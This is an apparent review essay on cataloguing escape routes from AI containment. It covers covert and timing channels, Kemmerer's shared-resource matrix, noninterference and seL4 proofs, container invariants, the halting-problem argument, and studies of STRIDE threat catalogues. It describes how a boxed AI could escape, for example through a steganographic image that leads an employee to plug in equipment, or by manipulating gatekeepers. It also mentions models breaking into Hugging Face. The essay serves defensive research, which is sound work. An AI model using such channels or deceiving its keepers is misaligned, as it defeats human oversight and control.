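The containment lists are weakest on real examples, because they had to rely on thought experiments where Howard had thousands of reports. He could summarise how often attackers used particular tools and vulnerabilities. Without that information, the containment lists are less useful to defenders. The 2012 list, for example, includes both social engineering and signals through hardware but doesn't show which is the more likely route.

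### A message hidden in a picture

Suppose a contained AI produces images as part of its permitted work, and one carries a hidden message. The message reaches an employee outside the containment team and leads her to do something that looks harmless, such as plugging in a piece of equipment, which gives the AI a connection to the outside. Babcock and colleagues mention each of these elements, though not as a single scenario. The table shows which categories the case could fit.

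| Source of the classes | Possible class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lampson | Legitimate channel | The AI is there to produce images |
| Yampolskiy | Social engineering | The message gets a person to act |
| Yampolskiy | Information leaking in | The AI may first have to learn about the employee and the equipment |
| Armstrong | Message hidden in permitted output | The image carries more than its viewers can see |
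| Armstrong | Social engineering | The message gets a person to act |
| Babcock and colleagues | Message to someone outside the team | The employee does not work on containment |
| Babcock and colleagues | Social manipulation | The AI has to influence what she does |
| Barrett and Baum | Unanticipated interaction | Only if the designers had not thought of it |

In Lampson's entry, the path is legitimate and only the hidden message is illicit, because the designers intended the images to convey something to people. This may look odd, since a hidden message sounds like a typical covert channel, and security engineers could easily disagree.

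Landwehr and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a programmer plants a Trojan horse (a program that looks useful but abuses its user's access rights) that leaks secrets through a covert channel. They treat this as one case with two flaws. The picture escape can be divided the same way, since the image got through with its message intact and an untrained employee was able to connect important equipment. Each of these failures is easier to classify than the whole escape.

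Howard's scheme offers another way to handle it. According to *Hyökkäysten taksonomia*, a Finnish summary of the scheme, Howard describes an attack in columns for the attacker, the tool, the access it gives, the result and the objective, in that order. An analyst chooses an entry from each column. For the picture, the AI would be the attacker, the hidden message would be its tool and the employee's action would provide the access, so the analyst would not have to decide whether the escape was mainly a matter of images or of people.

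The overlap does little harm to a defender who wants to stop this escape, because breaking the chain at any point is enough. Babcock and colleagues suggest adding noise to the AI's output to destroy hidden messages, controlling how people view the output, and warning everyone near the machine about actions that carry unexpected risks. Any of these might work, and a team that finds the case under two headings may think of two defences.

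The harm comes when a team assigns each class to a different person. Whoever is responsible for the AI's output may assume that the hidden message is a training problem, while whoever trains the staff may concentrate on the few people who talk to the AI. Neither would then cover the employee in the example. A team can avoid this by making somebody responsible for each step of the escape, however it classifies the escape as a whole.

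Overlap also makes coverage figures unreliable. A laboratory might train its guards to recognise manipulation but have no plan for a genuine offer or a threat. Babcock and colleagues give these dangers two entries, so the laboratory covers 50 per cent of this part of their list. Yampolskiy gives them one entry, so the same defences cover either 100 per cent or none of this part of his.

### A rough list as a prompt or a vocabulary

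These tests may be too demanding, because a list can remind people where to look even if its classes overlap. Security analysts have long used lists this way. In the early 1970s they developed the Flaw Hypothesis Methodology, in which they studied how a system worked, guessed where it might have flaws, tested the guesses and used the confirmed flaws to guide further guesses. Landwehr and colleagues report that most serious attempts to find flaws by trying to break into systems used this method. A 1975 account of it lists generic flaws and attacks without organising them systematically.

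The Protection Analysis project started in the mid-1970s at the University of Southern California. According to *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, a later taxonomy of software security errors, it aimed to let anybody find security errors by searching for known patterns, even without knowledge of computer security. The researchers recorded more than 100 errors from six operating systems. They began with ten categories and later reorganised them into four.

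Landwehr and colleagues report that these researchers considered their method very successful at finding errors but could not automate it. The researchers never published their database, which no longer exists, so their success is hard to check. Still, the project suggests that a set of categories can seem useful to experts before it is precise enough for a machine or a novice to apply.

The case for a shared vocabulary is stronger, because people who respond to computer attacks have put one into practice. Howard and Longstaff designed their common language so that organisations could fit their own, more specific terms into it. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, written for security incident response teams, explicitly drops the requirement that each incident belong to only one class. It strongly advises teams to use only the main categories when they deal with other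 organisations, because the finer ones would cause confusion. It allows finer sorting within a team but questions whether that would be worth the extra effort.

A containment list could be useful without having exclusive or exhaustive classes. But it would still need clear definitions, so that different laboratories mean the same thing by "covert channel", and entries that people can act on. Landwehr and colleagues generally tried to include a category only where it might help somebody find a flaw or prevent one. By that standard, undiscovered physics should be removed, since nobody knows how to look for it. Information leaking in overlaps with other classes and is not itself an escape, but it should stay because the keepers can check what they let the AI read.

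## Can a catalogue of escape channels be complete?

None of the containment lists is exhaustive. Someone could still try to write a complete one and support that claim by logic, by deriving the list from a model of the system, or by specifying what the container must guarantee instead of listing attacks.

The easiest way to make a catalogue complete is by logic. Every escape either goes through a person or does not, so a catalogue with the entries "through people" and "not through people" omits nothing. But it is nearly useless, because "not through people" covers software flaws, cooling fans and undiscovered physics alike, and a team that has to defend against all of these learns nothing from it. Dividing that entry into "through software" and "not through software" keeps the catalogue complete, but "not through software" is still a catch-all.

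A list like this can help with assigning work. If a laboratory makes one person responsible for each of the two entries, every escape is covered by someone's job. But whoever is responsible for everything that doesn't go through people still needs a way to find out what that includes.

### Deriving the channels from the system

In 1983 Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, described a systematic way to look for covert channels. Earlier methods had mostly been ad hoc, he writes, and gave little assurance that anyone had found every channel. His own method starts from the design of the system. Two programs can signal to each other covertly only through something they share, so the analyst lists what they share and checks each item:

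1. List the shared resources, meaning anything that more than one program can read or change. One program may be able to see a file's size while another sees only whether the file is locked, so each attribute gets its own row in a table.
2. List the operations that programs can ask the system to perform. Each gets a column.
3. Read the description of each operation. Write R in a cell if the operation refers to that attribute and M if it modifies it.
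4. Add the indirect references. Suppose checking a number reveals the result of an earlier operation, and that operation depended on a password file. Checking the number may then reveal something about the passwords, so it gets an R in the password row too. Repeat until there is nothing to add.
5. Discard every row that lacks either an R or an M, because a signal needs something that one program can change and the other can detect.
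6. Examine the remaining rows. A row is harmless if the two programs may communicate that way anyway, if the receiver learns nothing useful, or if sender and receiver are the same program. Otherwise it is a potential channel.

For example, a contained program and an outside program might run on the same computer and share three resources: a secret file, which the operating system blocks the outside program from opening; a report, which the contained program may write and the outside program may read; and the free space on the disk. Copying the secret file uses disk space. Writing the report replaces one page with another of the same length, so the free space doesn't change.

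| Shared resource | Copy the secret file | Write the report | Read the report | Check free space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the secret file | R | – | – | (R) |
| Contents of the report | – | M | R | – |
| Amount of free disk space | R, M | – | – | R |

The R in brackets comes from step 4. Copying the file changes the amount of free space by an amount that depends on the file, and checking the free space reads the changed number. The outside program could therefore learn the length of a file that it is not allowed to open.

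No operation modifies the secret file, so its row can be ruled out. The report can be both read and modified, but the programs are allowed to communicate through it. That leaves free disk space as a possible channel. The contained program can copy the file to send a 1 or do nothing to send a 0, and the outside program checks whether the free space has fallen.

Kemmerer also requires that the programs have some way to start and to stay synchronized, which they have if the computer gives them strictly alternating turns. The analyst then estimates the channel's speed so that the designers can decide whether to block it, add noise or ignore it. At one bit per pair of turns and 50 pairs a second, a 1,000-bit message would take 20 seconds.

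Kemmerer's example is a toy system with ten attributes and eight operations. Five of the attributes could be both read and modified, and two of those turned out to be potential storage channels. He also reports using the method on a real system, a secure front end for a network. The channels it revealed typically carried 20 bits a second, and at worst 5,000, before allowing for noise. The designers changed the system to block or slow them.

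This improves on the containment lists because filling in the table revealed that disk space could be used for signalling, without anyone having to think of it first. Engineers can also check the result cell by cell.

But Kemmerer claims only that the method increases assurance, not that it guarantees analysts will find every channel. Its weakness is that analysts have to think of the right headings for the table. If the analyst in the small case had not thought of free space as a resource, the table would have had only two harmless rows and missed the channel, even with every cell filled in correctly.

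Kemmerer shows how the headings depend on the level of detail. An analyst working from an English description cannot find every channel, so Kemmerer recommends repeating the analysis on the formal specification and again on the code. For example, the description of his toy system lets any number of programs read a file at once, but real code might set a maximum. A program could then be refused access because too many others were already reading the file, and the refusal would be a signal.

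Adding one operation can also change the result. When Kemmerer let programs give up the processor before their turn ended, a previously harmless attribute became a timing channel. In a timing channel, the sender varies how long something takes and the receiver uses a clock to read the message. With no other programs running and perfectly regular switching, this one could carry up to 6,369 bits a second. To represent it, he had to add a row for the system clock. *Detecting Covert Channels*, a UT Austin lecture slide set, says the method works for storage channels but not for timing channels.

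On Multicians, a website about the early operating system Multics, an engineer recalls seeing one program pass typed words to another, with a few errors, through a channel that neither was supposed to have. He concluded that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". This is a sound rule for deciding what belongs in a catalogue, but it makes the catalogue very long, because programs on a modern computer share most of the hardware.

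Kemmerer also assumes a single processor that runs only one program at a time. A laboratory that trains AI systems on many linked machines doesn't meet that condition. His method also excludes any route that the programs have permission to use, such as the report. For a contained AI, the permitted output may be the most dangerous channel in the table, because the AI can use it both to persuade people and to send hidden messages.

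### Proving that nothing gets through

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) avoids listing resources by starting from what outsiders can see. It defines one group of users as noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group sees.

They treat the computer as a machine that moves from one state to the next as users give it commands. Call the contained users G and the outsiders H. Let w be a history, meaning a sequence of commands together with the user who gave each one, and let w − G be the same history with all of G's commands deleted. Then G does not interfere with H if

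see(u, w) = see(u, w − G)

for every outsider u in H and every possible history w, where see(u, w) is what u sees after w.

The disk example fails this test. In a history where the contained program copies the file and the outside program then checks the free space, deleting the copying changes the number the outside program reads. A system that passes has no channel from G to H through anything defined as an output in the model. The condition covers every possible history, including sequences of commands that only a superintelligence would think of.

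Although it lists no individual channels, this is the closest anyone has come to a complete catalogue, but it depends on a model. Goguen and Meseguer distinguish the policy, which states what must not influence what, from the model, which describes the system. They recommend working out what a community needs, expressing those needs formally, modelling the system the community uses, and proving that the model satisfies the policy. Only the proof is purely mathematical. They assume that users may also get information by means outside the system, which they do not try to describe. If the model leaves the sound of the cooling fan out of the outputs, the proof can still succeed for a machine that signals with its fan.

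Full noninterference would also make a contained AI useless, as Chalmers saw in discussing a leakproof singularity, so a laboratory would have to exempt the AI's answers. Goguen and Meseguer leave out what people can infer from information they are allowed to have, and a proof of noninterference does not protect against an answer that persuades its reader.

The best-known attempt to prove such a property of real software involves seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. In slides from 2013, researchers at NICTA, an Australian research organisation, announced a noninterference theorem for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, the first for any general-purpose kernel. They added that the theorem does not cover timing channels.

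According to seL4's page on the proofs, related results imply that the kernel is free of whole classes of common programming error, such as writing past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The proof also covers flaws that nobody has found, which no list of known flaws can do. By contrast, Babcock and colleagues found recent critical vulnerabilities in major sandboxing products.

The guarantee holds under conditions that seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out. They include these:

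- About 340 lines of assembly code, on ARM processors, are correct.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- Other devices that can write directly to memory are either absent or well behaved.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model of the hardware captures every relevant information channel.

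The kernel's developers write of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." Their conclusion that secrets do not leak therefore holds only for the channels visible in the model, which include all storage channels inside the kernel but no timing channels.

Publishing the assumptions is useful because, as seL4's developers point out, a sceptic can examine a few specific items instead of thousands of lines of code. But the list then has to be complete. The developers admit that on one point, about how the kernel uses memory, their machine-checked proof "doesn't force us to be complete", so readers have to trust that the developers found all the necessary conditions.

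### What the model left out

In 2018, researchers published a set of attacks on processors, including Spectre, the best known. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and starts running them early. It also keeps recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. Both techniques leave traces that change how long later operations take. A program can therefore obtain information about another program by timing its own operations, even when the operating system has given the two entirely separate memory.

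Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* why such attacks get past a correct kernel. They exploit features below the interface between hardware and software, which has never specified how fast the hardware works. Even a perfect model of the interface could therefore leave out those features.

The seL4 theorem excluded timing channels five years before Spectre, so Spectre did not refute it. Timing channels had been in the oldest catalogue for 45 years, as Lampson's example of varying the load on a shared machine, and Sison cites cache attacks from 2006. But nobody could have learned from the catalogue or the proof that processors already on sale were vulnerable to Spectre.

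The remedy is to extend the model. Researchers in Sison's group worked out that the operating system must either give each program its own part of every hardware feature that affects timing, or clear the feature before switching programs and then wait for a fixed time, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing. They tested common processors and found that some had no instruction to clear certain features, which left channels that software could not close. They have since helped develop an experimental processor with the missing functions, and they are working on a proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks on such hardware.

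If they succeed, the proof will be complete relative to a larger model, but that model will also leave things out. Yampolskiy's attacks beyond current physics are the extreme case, because nobody can model them without knowing the physics involved.

A more practical difficulty is that an AI laboratory could build its container around a verified kernel and still have a great deal of unverified software surrounding it. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a version for multicore processors as work in progress, while AI research runs on large numbers of graphics processors. The slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* quote a former Nvidia driver developer, who estimated that one part of a graphics driver had between one and two million lines of code. That is more than a hundred times the length of the C code covered by the seL4 theorem.

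### Saying what the container must guarantee

The same slides take another approach. They define a container as a computing environment that enforces seven invariants, which are conditions that must hold whatever the AI does:

- The container runs only the code its operators want, in the places they want.
- It has no unexpected input or output channels.
- Its log files and debugging information are accurate.
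- Its tripwires are reliable.
- Its operators can reproduce what it does.
- They can reset it securely.
- It keeps tests isolated.

An invariant can cover many attacks at once. For example, some malicious programs survive a restart by hiding in one of the computer's components. The requirement for a secure reset covers all such programs, whichever component they hide in. A catalogue of attacks would need an entry for each component, and a new entry whenever another hiding place was found.

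Some of these conditions can also be tested without knowing the attack. *The AGI Containment Problem* recommends recording a system's inputs, its software versions and the starting values of its random number generators, so that developers can repeat a run exactly. If two supposedly identical runs differ, something unrecorded has influenced one of them, which is evidence of an unlisted channel even if nobody yet knows what it is. The test would not detect a leak that happens the same way in both runs.

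The invariant "No unexpected input or output channels" is harder to check, because it restates Lampson's problem as a goal without providing a test for whether a system meets it. A team can verify it only by searching for channels, perhaps with Kemmerer's matrix, or by proving noninterference for a model of the system.

A list of guarantees can also be incomplete. All seven conditions may hold until the AI persuades a gatekeeper to release it. The slides treat this danger separately, as a matter of policy on who may see which outputs. They suggest, for instance, that publishing an output is much riskier than showing it to developers. The container can enforce such a policy, but it can't ensure that the policy is a good one.

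Still, a short list of guarantees is probably easier to review than a long list of attacks. A reviewer can ask whether an AI could do harm while every guarantee held, and would quickly think of an AI that persuades its gatekeeper. To find a gap in a list of attacks, the reviewer has to think of an attack that isn't on it.

### The argument from the halting problem

Some researchers think mathematics rules out reliable containment altogether. The best-known argument for this, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), rests on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

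Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result. It is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure for predicting harm, which they call Harm(R, D). They show that it cannot exist in general:

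1. Suppose that Harm(R, D) always finishes and always answers correctly whether running R on D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. Running T harms nobody in itself, so the new program harms people if T stops on I, and only then.
4. Ask Harm about the new program. The answer reveals whether T stops.
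5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so there is no such procedure.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" applies a result from computability theory to a superintelligence by assuming that it can imitate any other computer program, that its inputs can be arbitrarily complex, and that at least one of its available actions harms people. The paper concludes that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

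The proof is valid, but its conclusion concerns a procedure that has to work for all programs. Many individual programs are easy to judge. For example, a program that only prints the number 4 will stop. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that Turing's result does not make every program unpredictable.

Turing's theorem also requires a machine with unlimited memory, which no laboratory has. A closed computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it must have been in some state twice, and since each state determines the next, it will loop for ever. Ten bits give 1,024 states, which a person could check in an afternoon. With a gigabyte, the number of states has more than two billion digits, so the problem is still solvable in principle, but this method is hopeless in practice. Showing that a particular finite box cannot be made safe therefore requires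 an argument about that box.

Another objection is that a laboratory might not need the always-correct checker that the theorem rules out. It might be content with one that never passes a dangerous program but sometimes rejects a harmless one. Kemmerer's method takes a similar approach. When a specification doesn't say what an operation refers to, the analyst assumes that it may refer to everything. Goguen and Meseguer complain that methods of this type produce many cases that cannot occur but that somebody still has to analyse. However, accepting these false alarms means an analyst can avoid missing a channel in the model without having to predict every program exactly.

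More importantly, the argument assumes that the box works. Alfonseca and colleagues introduce it with a best case in which people can contain a superintelligence perfectly and want to test whether to let it out. Step 3 also assumes that T is isolated from the world. The theorem is therefore about judging what a program would do if it were free to act. It gives no direct reason to think that a particular container can be escaped or that a particular list of channels is incomplete. The seL4 theorem, by contrast, is about the kernel and doesn't require anyone to predict what the programs running on it will do.

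Alfonseca and colleagues point out that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. But people want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics and poverty, where the input is the state of the world. However good the box is, somebody will eventually have to decide whether it is safe to act on its output, and no algorithm can make that decision correctly in every case.

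Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues have made their claim more precise over time. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) called containment impossible in principle. In 2021 they wrote that *total* containment is impossible, and added that people can use approximate solutions for such problems. At best, these would leave an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero.

### When one missing route is enough

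Yampolskiy argues that even a tiny error rate, which would please most security engineers, isn't good enough for a superintelligence. Ordinary security aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, and a company can usually recover from one by restoring its data, compensating its customers and repairing the flaw. If a superintelligence gets out even once, recovery may be impossible.

Suppose a container stops 99 per cent of escape attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that it stops 100 attempts in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A bank might accept losing one attempt in a hundred, but a defender who must prevent every escape would more likely than not have failed by then. The defender's odds would be even worse against a capable AI, because it would learn from its failures and concentrate on the weakest point.

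A gap in the catalogue is more harmful if the first escape is final, because nobody can update the list afterwards. In ordinary security, the first attack by an unlisted route does some damage, but defenders can then add the route to the list. A statistical estimate of how many routes are missing would not help much unless it were zero.

The argument depends on the assumption that escape is irreversible. That may be true of a superintelligence, but it was not true of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and investigators could study what had happened. With such systems, defenders can still learn from failures, as they do elsewhere in computer security.

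In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) questions another assumption, which he calls the Universal Exploitability Premise. It holds that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to critical authority, such as control of essential infrastructure, and that a superintelligence will find it. Luuk accepts that if the premise is true, safety measures based on control would ultimately be futile, and people would have to rely on giving the AI the right goals.

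But he denies that a superintelligent AI would necessarily bypass the controls quickly. To do so, it would have to find a flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responds. Whether it can do each of these depends on how people built the particular system. An AI may never escape through a flaw that it cannot reach or can exploit only after a long delay.

Luuk proposes guarding anything critical from the AI with independent checkpoints, such as physical keys and rules that require several people to approve an action. In his simulation of a purely digital setting, a superintelligent agent completed its discoveries 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps required slow authorisation, it was only 2.8 times as fast, because it wastes little time on bad ideas and so spends a larger share of its time waiting for approval. As Luuk says, the simulation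 illustrates his assumptions. It does not measure how real AI systems behave.

Luuk's reply shows that the premise is unproven, but not that it is false. The reply is also weakest for software test environments, the containers that this literature mostly covers. Luuk concedes that in purely digital settings an AI can run its trials at the speed of the computer, and may gain control and use it before anyone can respond. Checkpoints can also fail together if one flaw lets the AI forge all the approvals, or if the people who hold the keys believe the same story.

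Even so, Luuk's proposal gives defenders a way to guard against escape routes they haven't thought of. A catalogue helps them block only the routes out of the test environment that somebody has named. If an engineer must turn a physical key before any command reaches a power station, the key blocks commands from an escaped AI whichever route the AI took, as long as the engineer doesn't turn it.

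## Do people who work from a threat catalogue find more threats?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a catalogue helps people find escape channels in AI containment. Researchers have studied students and professionals looking for threats to ordinary computer systems, but in most of these experiments everyone had a list. The results therefore show how well people use a list, but not whether they would have done worse without one.

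### Air traffic professionals with and without a catalogue

One small experiment did include a group with no catalogue. *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) summarises its results, and Labunets's doctoral thesis gives the figures.

In May 2014, 15 professionals from Italian air traffic companies assessed a plan for a remote control tower, where controllers watch an airport through cameras and other sensors instead of a window. They had to identify threats to the system and choose security controls to counter them. Each worked alone for two days, using the same risk assessment method. Ten had a catalogue of threats and controls, and five had only their own knowledge. Industry experts from outside the research team then rated the work from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

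| Participants | Catalogue | Number of people | Average score for threats | Average score for controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security experts | Yes | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| Security experts | No | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Non-experts in security | Yes | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Non-experts in security | No | 0 | – | – |

Security experts with a catalogue did much better than those without. If catalogues made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 2 times in 100 for threats and 3 in 100 for controls. But the groups had only four and five people, so one or two unusually able analysts could account for much of the gap. "Expert" is also generous, since only three participants had any experience assessing security risks, and none had more than two years.

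The scores measure quality rather than completeness. Labunets chose not to count threats because participants could copy any number from a catalogue, relevant or not. Under the assessors' guidelines, a list of threats that were not specific to the remote tower scored only 2, however long it was. One assessor called the best submission excellent because it was the only one with a threat specific to air traffic, the loss of safe separation between aircraft.

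The experiment is reasonable evidence that a catalogue helped people with some security knowledge produce a better analysis. But nobody drew up a full list of the threats to the tower, so the experiment can't show what share of them anyone found, and we don't know whether people using a catalogue missed fewer.

### Do novices or experts gain more?

Companies often hope a catalogue can substitute for scarce security expertise. De Gramatica and colleagues report that non-experts with catalogues identified threats and controls of the same quality as experts without them. The figures in the thesis don't establish that the quality was equal. The non-experts scored 0.3 points lower on average, and with so few participants a difference of that size could easily be chance.

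But failing to find a difference doesn't show that two groups are equal. Labunets therefore also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a gap larger than a chosen size, here 0.7 points on the five-point scale. The data could not rule out such a gap. The p-values were 0.15 for threats and 0.12 for controls, both above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The non-experts may have matched the experts or may have been clearly worse.

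The table has an empty row because no non-experts worked without a catalogue, so how much novices gain from one is unknown. Non-experts with a catalogue scored 2.50. Without it, they might have scored 1, which would make them the main beneficiaries, or they might have scored 2.50 anyway. The experiment measured a gain only for experts, of 1.32 points for threats and 0.95 for controls.

Interviews after the experiment suggest why experts might benefit. Experts tended to think first and then check the catalogue for anything they had forgotten. Non-experts used it as a starting point and worried more about finding their way around it. An expert who reads a general entry can probably tell whether it applies to a remote tower and what form it would take there, while a novice may only be able to copy it down. Non-experts were still more satisfied with the catalogue than experts were. Labunets suggests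 that people without experience welcome any support, and that the non-experts could not judge how good the catalogue was.

Labunets reviews earlier studies that give mixed support for putting expertise into a document. In one study, a catalogue of software requirements improved people's work significantly only when they combined it with a systematic method. Another found that a well-known collection of design patterns (standard solutions to common programming problems) did not help novices learn about design. A third did not show that security patterns made designers more productive or their designs more secure.

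### Are specific lists better than general ones?

Each of the ten professionals with a catalogue used one of two. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, wrote one for its own field, with 32 threats and 51 controls in 155 pages. The German Federal Office for Information Security publishes a general one, with 621 threats and 1,444 controls in about 2,500 pages. A participant without a catalogue watched colleagues use the general one and said that "they kept on getting lost in the pages" and that they came up with the same two or three items each time.

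Labunets compared the two catalogues in a separate experiment with 18 master's students, first reported in *Which security catalogue is better for novices?* (2015). The students, who knew almost nothing about air traffic, worked in pairs on the same remote tower. Five pairs used the specific catalogue and four used the general one.

| Average score out of 5 | Specific catalogue | General catalogue |
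|---|---|---|
| Quality of threats | 3.33 | 3.08 |
| Quality of controls | 3.27 | 3.58 |
| How useful students found the method for threats | 3.60 | 3.11 |
| How useful students found the method for controls | 3.66 | 3.22 |

The pairs with the specific catalogue produced slightly better threats and slightly worse controls, and neither difference was statistically significant. They did find the method more useful. So the students preferred the specific list, but their work gives no clear reason to think it served them better. (Their scores are higher than those of the professionals without security expertise, but the assessors expected more from professionals, so the two experiments cannot be compared on this point.)

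The comparison also mixes the effect of specific wording with the effects of length and layout. The specific catalogue was far shorter, and participants could move more easily from a threat to the controls against it. Testing whether specific wording helps would require comparing lists of similar length and layout.

Practitioners adapt general threat lists to their own fields. *AegisShield*, a 2025 work on threat modelling with generative AI, reviews some adaptations of STRIDE, Microsoft's threat catalogue. They include STRIDE-AI, for machine learning, and DIREST, a version for drone services that prioritises attacks that put the service out of action. These adaptations show that users think a general list needs tailoring, but they are not evidence that tailored lists find more threats.

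### What people overlook with the list in front of them

STRIDE is an acronym for six categories of threat:

- spoofing, or pretending to be another user or program
- tampering with data or other resources
- repudiation, or denying having done something
- information disclosure
- denial of service, or making a system unavailable
- elevation of privilege, or gaining access rights that one should not have

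An analyst first draws a diagram of the system, showing its users, programs, data stores and the data that flow between them. A table lists which of the six threat categories apply to each kind of element. A user, for example, is open to spoofing and repudiation, while a program is open to all six. For each combination of element and category, the analyst works through a tree of concrete threats and picks those that apply. The standard reference book has 12 such trees.

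Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students using STRIDE over three years of a university course (*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, 2015). In the first two years, ten teams analysed all or part of a system for publishing newspapers online. They started in a four-hour laboratory session and had about ten days to finish at home.

Two of the researchers decided which threats in the trees applied to the system, then marked the reports independently. They disagreed on fewer than 4 per cent of the 260 threats that the teams reported. They used two measures:

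precision = correct threats ÷ all the threats a team reported

recall = correct threats ÷ all the threats the team should have found

The average team reported about 21 correct threats and 5 wrong ones, and missed 39. Its precision was therefore 21 ÷ 26, or about 81 per cent, and its recall was 21 ÷ 60, or 35 per cent. (Averaging the teams' individual rates gives 81 and 36 per cent.) In the third year, four more teams analysed a version with some security already built in. Their precision was 76 per cent and their recall 31 per cent.

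The students were mostly right about the threats they reported but missed about two thirds of the ones that applied. Every missed threat was in the catalogue they had been told to use, so having the catalogue did not ensure that they worked through all of it. Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting. They had the impression that the number of threats overwhelmed the students, since the tree for denial of service alone had 20 endpoints.

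Results also varied widely between teams, with one finding 53 of its 55 threats and another 8 of 60. Time spent had no measurable relation to the number of correct threats, so longer hours do not explain the gap.

The marking scheme counted a threat as correct only if it matched an endpoint of one of the trees. A student who thought of a genuine threat outside the trees would have been marked wrong, and a threat missing from both the catalogue and the student's answers could not count as overlooked. The recall of 36 per cent therefore measures how much of the catalogue people used, but not how much of the danger the catalogue covers.

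The students rated STRIDE's steps as easy or of normal difficulty. They did not seem to realise how much they had missed, and the researchers confirmed this impression when they discussed the results with students at the final examination. The researchers recommend that training stress overlooked threats, to avoid overconfidence. But they never directly asked the students how complete they thought their work was. The study also had no group that worked without a list, so we cannot tell whether STRIDE made the students overconfident or they would have been overconfident anyway.

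The third year did provide a rough before-and-after comparison. The four teams first wrote security requirements for login and access rights without STRIDE, then added more after using it. At first, all four assumed that some form of login existed, although the assignment had asked them to deal with it. After using STRIDE, they called for hard-to-guess passwords, expiring sessions and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. They also considered how customers could tell that the site was genuine.

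This looks like a benefit, since the later requirements cover problems the teams had ignored. But every team did the exercise in the same order, and people often improve their work when they return to it. The researchers treat the observation as preliminary. They also noticed that some of the later requirements were too low-level, because the students had begun to think in terms of the boxes on their diagrams.

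### Does it matter how people use the list?

An analyst can apply the STRIDE trees to each element of a diagram separately or to interactions between elements, such as a sensor sending data to a control unit. In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) tested both versions on 110 master's students, who worked in 27 teams and had four hours to analyse a system that monitors people's homes.

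The lead researcher built a separate answer key for each team because the teams had drawn slightly different diagrams. A correct answer had to place the threat in the right part of the diagram and in the right category, and describe a realistic attack.

| | Element by element | Interaction by interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 14 | 13 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 62% | 49% |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 |

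Only the difference in recall was statistically significant. The teams that looked at interactions had a larger and more complicated table to consult, but the extra detail did not help them. Recall was higher than in the newspaper study, but this is not good evidence that these students were more thorough, because the two studies compiled their answer keys differently.

*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes a repeat of the comparison in which 45 students took part. One reason for the repeat was that earlier work had found similar precision but had not tested for equivalence, so an organisation could not conclude that the two variants were interchangeable.

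An older comparison, from software inspection, bears more directly on checklists. Reviewers search a document describing what a program should do for faults, usually either following a checklist or searching however they like. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) compared both approaches with a third, based on scenarios. The experiment involved 48 graduate students in teams of three. In the scenario method, each reviewer follows a systematic procedure for finding one class of fault, and different reviewers look for different classes. A later repeat with professionals, *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, starts from the same hypothesis, that scenarios will have a significantly higher success rate.

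In the 1995 experiment, the reviewers with scenarios found more faults than the others, and those with a checklist did no better than those who searched as they liked. The experiment tested for faults in a document rather than threats from an attacker, but it is a reason not to expect much from a list that everybody reads without anyone having particular responsibility for it. A team defending an AI container could follow the scenario method by, for example, giving one person a procedure for checking outputs and another a procedure for checking the staff with access to the machine.

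A different change of procedure affected which threats people found. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared STRIDE with a modified version, eSTRIDE. eSTRIDE users first work out what is valuable in the system, then follow scenarios through the diagram instead of visiting every element. According to a preprint of the study, the 15 participants came from two automotive organisations in different countries. In each organisation, one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE on the same system.

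Both methods produced the same number of threats in the time available, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones, so a simple count can mislead. Participants' security expertise also had a small effect on the quality of the results. Four teams are too few to settle which method is better.

### Language models as users of a catalogue

Since 2025, researchers have also tried giving the catalogue to a language model. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) reports that five models sorted threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories with at most 72 per cent accuracy. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2 assigned fewer wrong categories (higher precision), while Sonar and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed fewer right ones (higher recall). Newer models have since replaced these five, so the scores may no longer be a good guide to current models' performance.

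Putting a threat in the wrong category matters if the category determines the defence. The 2025 study warns that such errors may lead people to leave out a measure they need or pay for one they don't.

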